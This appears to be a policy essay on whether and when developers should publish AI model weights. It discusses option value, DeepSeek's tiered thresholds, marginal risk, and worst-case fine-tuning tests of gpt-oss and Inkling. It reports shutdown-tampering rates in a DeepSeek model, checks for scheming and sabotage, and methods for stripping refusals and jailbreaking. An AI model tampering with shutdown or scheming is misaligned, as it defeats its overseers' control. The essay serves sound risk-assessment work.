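The main argument for treating weights differently comes from economics papers published in 1974 about land and investment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that developing it now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and that this loss counts against developing even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". People who plan around the average of the possible outcomes, and ignore what they will learn, choose the irreversible option too often. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

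An invented example shows how this applies to weights. Publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it in either period does damage worth 150. By the second period, a test may have shown whether the model is dangerous.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 10 − (0.1 × 150) | 5 |
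| Wait for a perfect test, then publish only if the model is safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 10 − (0.1 × 150) | −5 |
| Wait, learn nothing and never publish | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for the test is worth 9, compared with 5 for publishing now. By waiting, the developer gives up the first period's benefits but avoids the damage in the one case in ten where the model is dangerous. A developer that asked only whether publishing would do more good than harm would publish now, since 5 is more than zero. Without a test, publishing now is the better choice, because the best the developer can do after waiting is to publish nothing, which is worth 0.

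Real tests miss things. Suppose the test never raises a false alarm but catches only a share *c* of dangerous models. Any dangerous model that slips through brings 10 in benefits and 150 in damage, a net loss of 140. Waiting is then worth:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − *c*) × 140 = 9 − 14(1 − *c*)

Waiting is worth 5, the same as publishing now, when *c* is about 0.71, so waiting is better only if the test catches more than about 71% of dangerous models. If the test catches 80%, waiting is worth 6.2, and if it catches 50%, waiting is worth only 2.

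With the same numbers, a "higher bar" means that the chance of danger must be lower before the developer publishes. If the developer could never learn anything more, publishing would be worthwhile as long as that chance was below 13.3% (20 divided by 150). If a perfect test is on its way, the developer should publish now only if the chance is below about 7.1%. Between those figures, publishing now does more good than harm on average, but waiting for the test does even better.

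When the chance of danger is well below 7.1%, there's no case for delay. At 1%, publishing now is worth 18.5 and waiting for a perfect test is worth 9.9. Most models that developers publish fall in this low range, including the small one in a crop-disease app, which is a good reason to make openness the default for them. The low risk also helps make sense of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2024 advice, which Toh and Jain recount. The agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. That approach was reasonable for weaker models but suits stronger ones less well, because evidence that arrives after a model's weights are published comes too late for that model.

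Hosted access reduces the loss from waiting. If hosting the model in the first period delivered 4 of the 10 and the host's safeguards prevented the damage, waiting for a perfect test would be worth at least 13.

The argument only works if the developer learns something while withholding the weights, so a company with no plan for further testing can't appeal to it. Some lessons also come from publishing. Thinking Machines points out that researchers discovered how shallow models' refusals are because they could study open weights directly. A developer can get part of this benefit by giving vetted researchers access to an unpublished model's weights, although fewer people will then study them.

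The most awkward problem is the estimated 10% chance of danger. If the chance were 5%, publishing now would be worth 12.5 and waiting 9.5, so publishing now would be the better choice. Nobody can measure the danger of a new model precisely enough to tell 5% from 10%, so in a close case, whoever picks the number decides the outcome. A company that sells hosted access benefits from a higher estimate, while one that wants downloads benefits from a lower one. This is the strongest version of the complaint about developers as gatekeepers. More careful arithmetic won't answer it, which is a reason to have people outside the release team check the estimate.

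### Withholding has lasting costs too

Defenders of open weights reject the assumption, used in the example so far, that waiting loses only one period's benefits. They think withholding weights also does permanent damage, mainly by concentrating power.

When only a few companies offer the strongest models, everyone else depends on them for access and has to accept their prices and rules. Anthropic's shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June is a small example of this dependence. Customers build their products around one supplier and find it expensive to leave. Startups that would have built on published weights are never founded, and people who would have learned to train and adapt such models learn something else. Publishing the weights two years later doesn't reverse these effects.

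People on the other side of the debate share this worry. DeepSeek gives it as a reason for publishing weights, since adaptable local defences make everyone less dependent on any single system, according to 程. Thinking Machines fears that expertise will be concentrated in a few laboratories.

The other lasting harm from withholding a model is lost defensive work. Defenders need models about as good as the attackers' to simulate attacks and prepare for them, and the letter's signatories argue that open weights give many more people such models. For example, Thinking Machines mentions that the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned its own open weights to build gpt-oss-safeguard, a tool that checks content against a written safety policy. If withholding a model delays work like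 this, some attacks will succeed in the meantime, and releasing the model later will not undo them.

Waiting can do enough lasting damage to make publishing the better choice. If *L* is the size of that damage, waiting with a perfect test is now worth 9 − *L*, which beats publishing only if *L* is less than 4. With a test that catches 85% of dangerous models, *L* must be less than 1.9, about a fifth of the value of one period of open release. Someone who thinks that concentrated power is among the worst dangers of AI could easily put *L* above 1.9.

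The size of *L* depends on the model. If similar models are already available to download, withholding one more does little to concentrate power, and publishing it adds little danger. The decision is hardest for a model well ahead of every open one, because both effects are then large.

Publishing weights also spreads power less widely than its defenders sometimes suggest. At 4 bits per weight, K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or eighteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people will run that at home, but plenty of companies can, and the Manhattan Institute argues that competition between them pushes prices towards the cost of the computing. That limits what the leading developers can charge, even if most users never download the weights.

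Amodei disputes the letter on defence. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers, and his main example is biology. A capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years in the best case. But in software, a defender who finds a flaw first can sometimes repair it within days. The signatories' argument is therefore much better for cyber than for biology, though even in cyber it depends on defenders installing the repairs.

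The lasting harms of withholding weights mostly build up over time. A refusal that nobody ever reviews might help lock in a monopoly, but a delay of a few months is unlikely to. These harms are therefore a much stronger objection to indefinite withholding than to a delay with a fixed end date and a test to be run before it.

### What each answer puts in the policy

The three positions lead to different wording. These clauses are invented, but each follows from its holders' arguments.

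| Position | Possible wording | If the tests are inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decision | "Approval for hosted access is not approval to publish weights. We decide on weights separately, and assume that users will remove refusals and that no filter or account ban applies." | The developer keeps the weights |
| Same tests | "Every model above [capability level] must pass the same tests before release. We test it in the form that outsiders will be able to use." | Depends on how the policy defines a pass |
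| Openness by default | "We publish the weights of every model we offer to the public, unless a test shows [named harm]. A decision to withhold expires after [period] unless we renew it and give reasons." | The developer publishes |

Gold would delete everything from "unless" on in the last clause. The second clause needs its second sentence because, without it, a developer could test the hosted service and publish the weights based on the result.

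The right-hand column matters most in practice, because tests of new models are often inconclusive. For a model near or beyond the strongest open ones, the option-value argument favours withholding the weights until better evidence arrives, provided the developer is working to get it. For a model well behind them, releasing the weights is the better default, and a long approval process would do more harm than it prevented. DeepSeek's policy works roughly like this, with conditions that get stricter as a model approaches the frontier.

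A separate decision on weight sharing can also have an expiry date, like the one in the third clause. When the period ended, the developer would have to decide again and explain its decision, though the weights would not become public automatically. This would answer much of the objection about concentrated power and make it harder for a company to withhold weights for commercial reasons while citing safety.

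Developers with no plans to publish weights need a rule as well, because plans can change within months, as Meta's did with Muse Spark.

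## Setting capability thresholds for publishing weights

A separate decision about publishing weights takes work, and most models don't need one, so a policy has to say how capable a model must be before the stricter rules apply. The threshold can be absolute, meaning that the model has a specific dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. It can also be relative to existing models, such as being better at hacking than any model people can already download.

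An absolute threshold doesn't move when a competitor releases a stronger model. But it is hard to test whether a model has crossed it, because no developer can hand a model to beginners and see whether they build a weapon. Developers use exam questions and practice tasks instead, and the results are often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that publishes its weights has fewer ways to respond to such doubt than one that hosts its model and can add safeguards.

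With a relative threshold, a developer can run the same tests on two models and compare the scores. The comparison also comes closer to measuring what a release would change. But the result depends on what other companies have released, so a developer could withhold a model in March and publish the same file in September, although nobody had made it safer.

DeepSeek uses relative thresholds to sort its models and absolute ones to decide the difficult cases.

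### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published its policy as a twelve-page summary. The next day, the Chinese news site Guancha noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and based its report on copies that users had saved. Guancha gives no reason for the removal, so the policy may still change.

Under its policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models available only through controlled interfaces. It makes the comparison separately for each of its four risk areas and, as 赵 reports, does not use overall rankings. In each area, it assigns the model to one of three tiers, whose conditions 程 and Yicai Global set out.

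| Tier | The model's ability in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict mitigation (preferably with measures that still work after release), tests without service-level safeguards, consideration of a phased rollout, and approval from the company's ethics committee |
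| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek also runs the tests without service-level safeguards on L1 models.

Grading each area separately matters because a model can be mediocre overall but dangerous in one area. In this invented example, a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | New model | Best open-weight model | Closed frontier | Tier |
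|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 70 | 60 | 68 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 55 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 64 | 62 | 70 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 58 | 71 | L1 |

The new model's average score is 59.75, and the best open-weight model's is 60. A policy based on averages would therefore put the new model in L1 and allow its release. DeepSeek's rules put it in L3 because of its hacking score, and ChinaTechNews confirms that one such score is enough to trigger the strictest conditions.

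A red line is an outcome or level of ability that a policy treats as unacceptable. According to Guancha, DeepSeek draws on five red lines from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The five lines cover four areas because the framework treats chemical and biological harm separately. The analysis covers where people would run the model, who might cause harm with it, and what it would enable them to do. 程 reports that for each harm, DeepSeek records its severity and likelihood, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk.

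If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead with the release as planned. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to the news site ifeng. Alibaba and Tencent also recently announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release, according to Guancha.

### What a comparison of scores can miss

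The test scores used to assign tiers like these are imprecise. If a test has 100 tasks and two models each complete about 60% of them, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 14 points between their scores. A new model that scores 58 when the best open model scores 60 might therefore be the stronger of the two. Telling them apart reliably would take nearly 5,000 tasks, and few tests of dangerous abilities are close to that long. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so its assessors have to decide how to treat near-ties. A cautious policy would put a model in L1 only when it is clearly weaker than the reference, and treat a near-tie as L2.

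The frontier reference, by contrast, understates competitors' capabilities, which happens to make the rule stricter. DeepSeek can test its closed competitors only through their interfaces, with the providers' filters on. A filter that blocks hacking questions lowers the competitor's score, so DeepSeek's unfiltered model reaches L3 sooner. Models that competitors keep for internal use don't count, which also lowers the reference.

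A more serious gap is that the scores don't account for who could run the model. Suppose the best open model scores 72 for cyberattack and needs eighteen data-centre chips, as Kimi K3 does, while a new model scores 70 and runs on a gaming computer. The new model is in L1, but publishing it would give far more people almost the same ability. A red-line analysis should reveal this, since it covers where people would run the model, but L1 models don't require one. Choosing reference models that cost about the same to run as the new model would be a simple fix.

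### Concordia AI and Z.AI's three zones

The open-weight framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI begins with the risk that would remain after release. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that outsiders have stripped of refusals or trained to do harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring through whatever feedback is available |
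| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take extra measures | Restrict or stage the release, for example by offering hosted access while the evaluation of the weights continues |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

A developer can move a model from red to green by reducing its risk before release. If the developer learns only after publishing the weights that the model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on defenders, platforms and other outsiders to limit the damage.

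To decide where a threshold should lie, Tse and colleagues consider four things:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, for what purpose, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could set off the harm, including criminals, careless users and flaws in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible without added safeguards, especially any ability that a harmful plan can't do without.
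- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover, for instance because companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for.

They recommend one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. DeepSeek's red-line analysis, as Guancha describes it, uses the first three but leaves out resilience. This omission is unfortunate because better defences are one of the few good reasons to publish a model that was too dangerous to publish a year earlier.

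### Why published weights need a wider safety margin

Tse and colleagues think a model should reach a given risk threshold at a lower level of capability if its developer plans to publish the weights. Publication removes the host's controls, which would otherwise reduce the risk somewhat, and gives every kind of user access at once. They distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams that can retrain the whole model; and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own.

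Their other reason is that estimates of the remaining risk are less reliable for published weights than for the same model behind an interface, because nobody can say with much confidence how long safety training will last once outsiders can alter the model.

Suppose the red line is 80 on a scale of assessed risk, and a developer's estimates could be wrong by 5 points for a hosted model and 15 for published weights. If the worst plausible value must not exceed the line, the developer can host a model with an estimated risk of up to 75, but publish one only up to 65. Because the red line is the same in both cases, the extra 10 points of margin come entirely from the developer's greater uncertainty about published weights.

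A release policy could count the same risk twice. Tse and colleagues also want developers to assess an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced outsider could create from it. If that estimate already assumes that somebody has removed every refusal, removable refusals are no reason to lower the threshold as well. The margin should cover what the tests can't settle, such as a better fine-tuning method invented next year or an unforeseen use. If a policy's writers don't explain what the margin is for, they will find it hard to defend the policy against developers who think, perhaps sometimes rightly, that it is too strict.

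### Whether to set a threshold for loss of control

DeepSeek grades every model for loss of control, while Tse and colleagues leave that risk out until they see substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The two documents conflict less than this suggests. The red lines Tse and colleagues adopt include loss of control, so a model that crossed that line would still be in their red zone. DeepSeek's policy also covers hosted models, and a company has to worry about losing control of those whether or not open release increases the risk.

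DeepSeek's broad definition of the risk covers self-copying, deception, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals, according to 赵. Concordia AI published its shutdown test of a DeepSeek model about a week before the policy came out, but DeepSeek hasn't said that the test was why it included the risk.

Publication could plausibly make this risk worse, because a provider can turn off a hosted model that starts to misbehave, but no one can turn off every downloaded copy. However, a developer's strongest model usually runs first inside the company, with access to its code and computers, so the most dangerous moment may come before release. I would still keep the threshold in a policy on weights. Once the developer has the test environment, testing for it costs little compared with testing for the other three areas, and such tests are the most likely source of the evidence that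 Tse and colleagues are waiting for.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon

The large American developers mostly wrote their thresholds with hosted models in mind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes their wording as it stood in December 2025. The table shows the chemical and biological thresholds for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the general definitions for Meta and Amazon.

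| Developer | What crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | The extent to which the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Other ways of carrying out the scenario, as "uniquely" implies |
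| Amazon | Abilities that could cause severe risks to public safety | Nothing stated |

None of these definitions sets a different level for published weights. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company's response depends largely on safeguards. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and for the next level, Critical, it requires safeguards even during development. Amazon applies "appropriate safeguards". Under Meta's wording, development stops if a model reaches the critical level and Meta can't mitigate the risk. These rules work for a hosted service, where the safeguards stay in place, but a company publishing weights for download would have to work out for itself which safeguards still count.

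Google DeepMind's thresholds would be the easiest to adapt because they mark the level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. An attacker who downloaded a model would have it in roughly that unmitigated state. Meta has the most practical need for a separate threshold for publishing weights, since it has begun publishing them again. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in its newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped.

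What each model is compared with, shown in the right-hand column of the table, matters more than the wording of the thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare a model with something fixed, while DeepSeek, in its tiers, compares it with whatever else is available at the time.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made comparisons with other available tools common in debates about open weights. It argued that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already make possible. If an encyclopedia explains how a virus spreads as well as a chatbot does, the chatbot's explanation adds almost no risk.

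Kapoor and colleagues' method starts by naming the threat. The assessor then works out how large the risk was without open models and how well existing defences cope with it, and looks for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. Finally, the assessor asks how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to existing research on misuse, they found that most of it couldn't establish the marginal risk. Two years later, Tse and colleagues still complain that most evaluations don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

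The method guards against panic and explains why a weak model needs only light rules, but it can go wrong when developers apply it repeatedly. Suppose ten companies publish models one after another, and each model carries 5% more risk than the one before. Every company can truthfully say that its release adds only 5%, but by the tenth release the total risk is 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63, times what it was at the start. A rule that allowed any 5% increase would have stopped none of them. Tse and colleagues, citing Bengio and colleagues, also warn that increases that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a large one.

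The 5% refers to risk, which can rise much faster than a test score. If an attack has twenty steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1.2% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. The score rises by an eighth while the risk rises about tenfold, so a developer that compares only scores can badly underestimate how much risk a release adds.

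DeepSeek's tiers hold up against this drift better than one might expect. An L1 model is by definition weaker than the best open one, so publishing it can't raise the reference for anyone else. Each of the ten releases above would be at least L2 and would need a red-line analysis. The drift comes in when some other company, with weaker rules, publishes a stronger model. Here is what then happens to the model from the earlier example, which scores 70 for cyberattack:

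| | Best open-weight model | Closed frontier | Tier of the model that scores 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 68 | L3 |
| Some months later | 66 | 78 | L2 |
| Later still | 72 | 85 | L1 |

The model is unchanged throughout. At first, DeepSeek could publish it only with a documented safety margin and the committee's approval. By the last row, the model no longer needs a red-line analysis, even if it would fail one. DeepSeek's general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk might still prevent its release, but the L1 procedure gives the assessors less reason to check for such risk.

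### Whether the drift is a mistake

Defenders of relative thresholds can reply that the risk of publishing the model has fallen. Once a model scoring 72 is available to download, an attacker gains little from one scoring 70, and withholding the weaker model deprives everyone else of something useful. This is largely right, and I think L1 is often the correct decision in the last row of the table, unless the new model is much cheaper to run or easier to alter.

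A model could drop from L3 to L1 in DeepSeek's tiers because software companies have repaired the flaws it would have found, which makes the world safer, or because a rival has already made the same danger available to everyone, which makes the world more dangerous. The tiers don't distinguish between these cases, so a lower tier doesn't mean the model has become safe. A policy should require assessors to record the reason for the drop, because the second case ought to prompt warnings to defenders and a reassessment of what the next model might do.

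One way to keep track is cumulative accounting, which measures the total increase since a fixed starting point. DeepSeek's assessors are supposed to record a cumulative contribution, and Tse and colleagues want developers to check periodically whether the trend has changed where the threshold should be. This works only if everyone counts from the same date. If five companies publish two models each and count only their own, each finds an increase of about 10%, and none records the total of 63%. OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids this problem, but it gets less informative every year because comparing a model with the tools of 2021 doesn't show how much the model adds to what attackers had last week. Recording comparisons with both 2021 tools and current ones takes little effort and shows the drift directly.

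Fixed red lines are the stronger protection because they can stop a release even when it adds little risk over the previous model. If risk starts at 50 and rises 5% with each model, and the red line is 80, the ninth model passes at about 77.6 and the tenth fails at 81.4. But if another developer ignores the line and publishes a model at 85, everyone who keeps to the rule gives up the benefits of their own release and may prevent very little harm. How little depends on what attackers could do with the rival model, which a developer has to estimate case by case.

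Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first establish that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The first two conditions would suit a policy on weights well. The third is hard to meet once weights are published, because outsiders can remove even the stronger safeguards.

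A developer that publishes weights above a red line should treat the release as an exception and explain it in writing, acknowledging that it has crossed the line. If its policy instead lets it publish them through a quiet change of tier, it abandons the red line without anyone having decided to.

### How to tell whether a safety margin means anything

L3 depends on a safety margin, but DeepSeek doesn't say how large it must be. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the requirement as documented evidence of a "sufficient" margin below the red lines. The documentation is internal, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full analyses. 程 lists how to quantify the margin among the questions the whole industry still has to work out.

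A vague margin would be hard to spot in a single decision but easy to see across several. Suppose the red line is at 80 and DeepSeek assesses three L3 models in a row, which score 60, 68 and 75. Each time, DeepSeek records that the margin is sufficient, although it has shrunk from 20 points to 12 and then to 5. If 5 is enough, the policy never required more, and the next team can argue for 3. The margin can also stay the same while the red line moves. A team that wants to publish a model that scores 78 might decide that it had a more serious harm in mind all along, and that the red line for that harm belongs at 95.

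Three checks can show earlier whether a margin constrains release decisions. Before testing starts, someone can ask the assessors to write down a result that would stop the release. If they can't name one, the margin isn't a constraint. The company can also apply its rule to models it has already dealt with. If they all pass, including any the company held back as too dangerous, the margin is too loose. Or it can give the same test results, without the model's name, to two groups of assessors. If only one group would publish, the decision depends on who assesses the results.

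While the analyses stay internal, outsiders would mainly see L3 models being released, each with a similar assurance. A long run of approvals doesn't prove that the margin has no effect, since the company may have fixed or dropped its risky models before anyone heard of them. But if the company never reports a delay, a removed ability or a changed version, outsiders have to take a lot on trust.

The obvious objection to a stricter rule is that risk doesn't come in points, and a policy that pretends otherwise will produce false precision. This is fair, and the numbers in these examples are only there to make the logic visible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless asks the companies that sign it for risk tiers that are measurable, and a margin can be specific without a risk score. Tse and colleagues pay particular attention to bottleneck abilities, the ones that most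 directly determine whether a harmful plan can succeed. Suppose an attack needs five such abilities, and the red line is a model that has them all. The margin could then be that the model still fails at two or more of the five after the developer has done its best to train them in. A different team could repeat the tests and check the answer. For example:

> "We publish weights only if our most dangerous fine-tuned version still lacks at least [number] of the abilities listed for each red line. We fix the list and the number before testing, and record any later change and the reason for it."

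Such a rule will sometimes block a model that would have done no harm, because the list includes an ability that attackers turn out not to need. It will also miss a route to the same harm that nobody listed. The developer can correct the first error by revising the list and publishing later, so when the assessors can't agree whether an ability belongs on the list, they should leave it on.

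## Testing the model as outsiders could modify it

Thresholds only work if the developer tests the model as outsiders could modify it. Developers usually test the version they offer to customers, with its filters and refusals, and neither is sure to last once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between models with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. Tests of the hosted version are therefore most misleading for the powerful models that a policy on weights is mainly about.

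Few developers publish tests of altered versions of their models. In a March 2026 review of leading open-weight models, Casper and colleagues knew of only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to make it dangerous before release.

### Three versions to test

Each version in the table answers a question that the one above it leaves open.

| Version | What the test shows | What it leaves out |
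|---|---|---|
| Without service-level safeguards | How the download behaves if nobody alters it | Abilities that refusals hide |
| With refusals removed | What the model can already do when it cooperates | Skills that further training could add |
| After worst-case fine-tuning | How dangerous a capable outsider could make it today | Better-equipped attackers and later tools |

Removing the service-level safeguards can change test results a lot. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found shutdown tampering rates of 40% without guardrails and 12% with them. Guardrails also raised the model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Concordia AI tested the model through a programming interface, so these results don't show what further effect fine-tuning could have.

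Testers also have to remove the model's refusals, because a model that won't answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), included long questions about biological threats. The released model scored 0 because it refused them all. The modified model scored higher than human experts, who scored roughly 20%. A developer that looked only at the released model's score would have concluded that the model was harmless in this area.

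Worst-case fine-tuning trains the model towards a harmful ability. An ordinary test shows the least that a model can do, since a better prompt might get more out of it. Fine-tuning brings the estimate closer to the most it can do, although a different team might get further.

The result depends on which attacker the testers simulate. A weekend's work on one rented machine is weak evidence of what a government could do in a year. Zhang therefore wants developers to describe the attacker before testing starts, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This also prevents a developer from deciding afterwards that a worrying result came from an unrealistically strong attacker.

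A small startup can't afford a full test of this kind for every model. Tse and colleagues would scale the effort to the model's capability. A model more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would get a simpler evaluation. The test also creates a dangerous version of the model, which the developer has to guard closely. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its modified versions.

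### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They applied OpenAI's most effective training techniques to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models the company planned to publish.

Further training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without reducing its general ability. The team then trained the model separately for biology and hacking. The biology training used web browsing and specialist material. The hacking training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that gave away the answers. The team left out AI self-improvement,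 the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold.

The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold in both areas. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals. It also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
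|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About level with o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slightly better than before the training, but within the margin of error and below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | 0% without hints, the same as every other model |

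The modified model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though often only slightly. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

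The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the three open-weight rivals. This made the test stricter for gpt-oss, because the rivals' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. The comparison with o3 was more generous to gpt-oss. It used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get out of the hosted model through jailbreaks, but real attackers also had to get past filters and account bans. A downloadable model about as good as o3 could therefore be more useful to them than the hosted one.

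Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their training data was small and patchy, they gave the model only basic tools, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Some margins of error were several points wide. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about gpt-oss in August 2025, when even o3 was well below the High threshold for hacking. It doesn't show how a much stronger model would perform, although the same design would work for testing one.

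### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines also tested Inkling in several forms before publishing it, mainly to see how it compared with existing open-weight models.

Internal tests of Inkling measured its knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could use that knowledge. A second set covered ordinary misuse, including tasks where the model used software tools. A third paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio, to check whether the model refused too much or too little. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

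Four outside organisations had early access to the model. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs of loss of control, such as scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models, or meaningfully weaker safeguards than those models have.

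The company then fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, and ran the weapons and hacking tests again. These versions gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines based its decision to publish partly on this result.

This test was weaker than OpenAI's in one respect. Thinking Machines describes fine-tuning the models to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at biology and hacking. The Inkling study therefore covers the second row of the first table well but provides less evidence about the third. Thinking Machines also reports conclusions without scores, so it is hard to tell how close the comparisons were. This kind of test may be enough for a model well behind the frontier, but the company expects to need a different approach as its models get stronger.

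### Safeguards meant to survive modification

The modified model would be much less worrying if a developer could build safeguards that outsiders couldn't remove. Researchers measure a safeguard's durability in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples. The toy model's refusal lasted three steps. Inventors of new safeguards often report that their safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues found that the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Results are hard to compare when every team chooses its own attacks and measures, so *TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared set.

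Filtering the training data has done better than safeguards added after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text filtered to remove biology that could help with weapons. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, and in one version a small AI model rechecked some of the flagged documents. The stricter version, without the second check, removed about 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training.

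The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format of a test of weapons-related biology, but their scores in unrelated subjects did not decline. The team then trained them on roughly 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing kind of material. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added later. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the best of the later safeguards. The many companies that fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes could therefore remove such a safeguard without meaning to.

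But 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $136 if each chip rents for $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues think the training material is the bigger obstacle, since the dataset and test questions they used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That could stop an individual but wouldn't stop a government with its own weapons scientists.

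Filtering also offers less protection when an attacker can supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models questions along with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models answered well. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects, reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood an attacker who used both fine-tuning and reference material. However, someone who already has the right document may not need much help from a model. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of how far a large model without the background knowledge lags behind one that has it when both can search the web.

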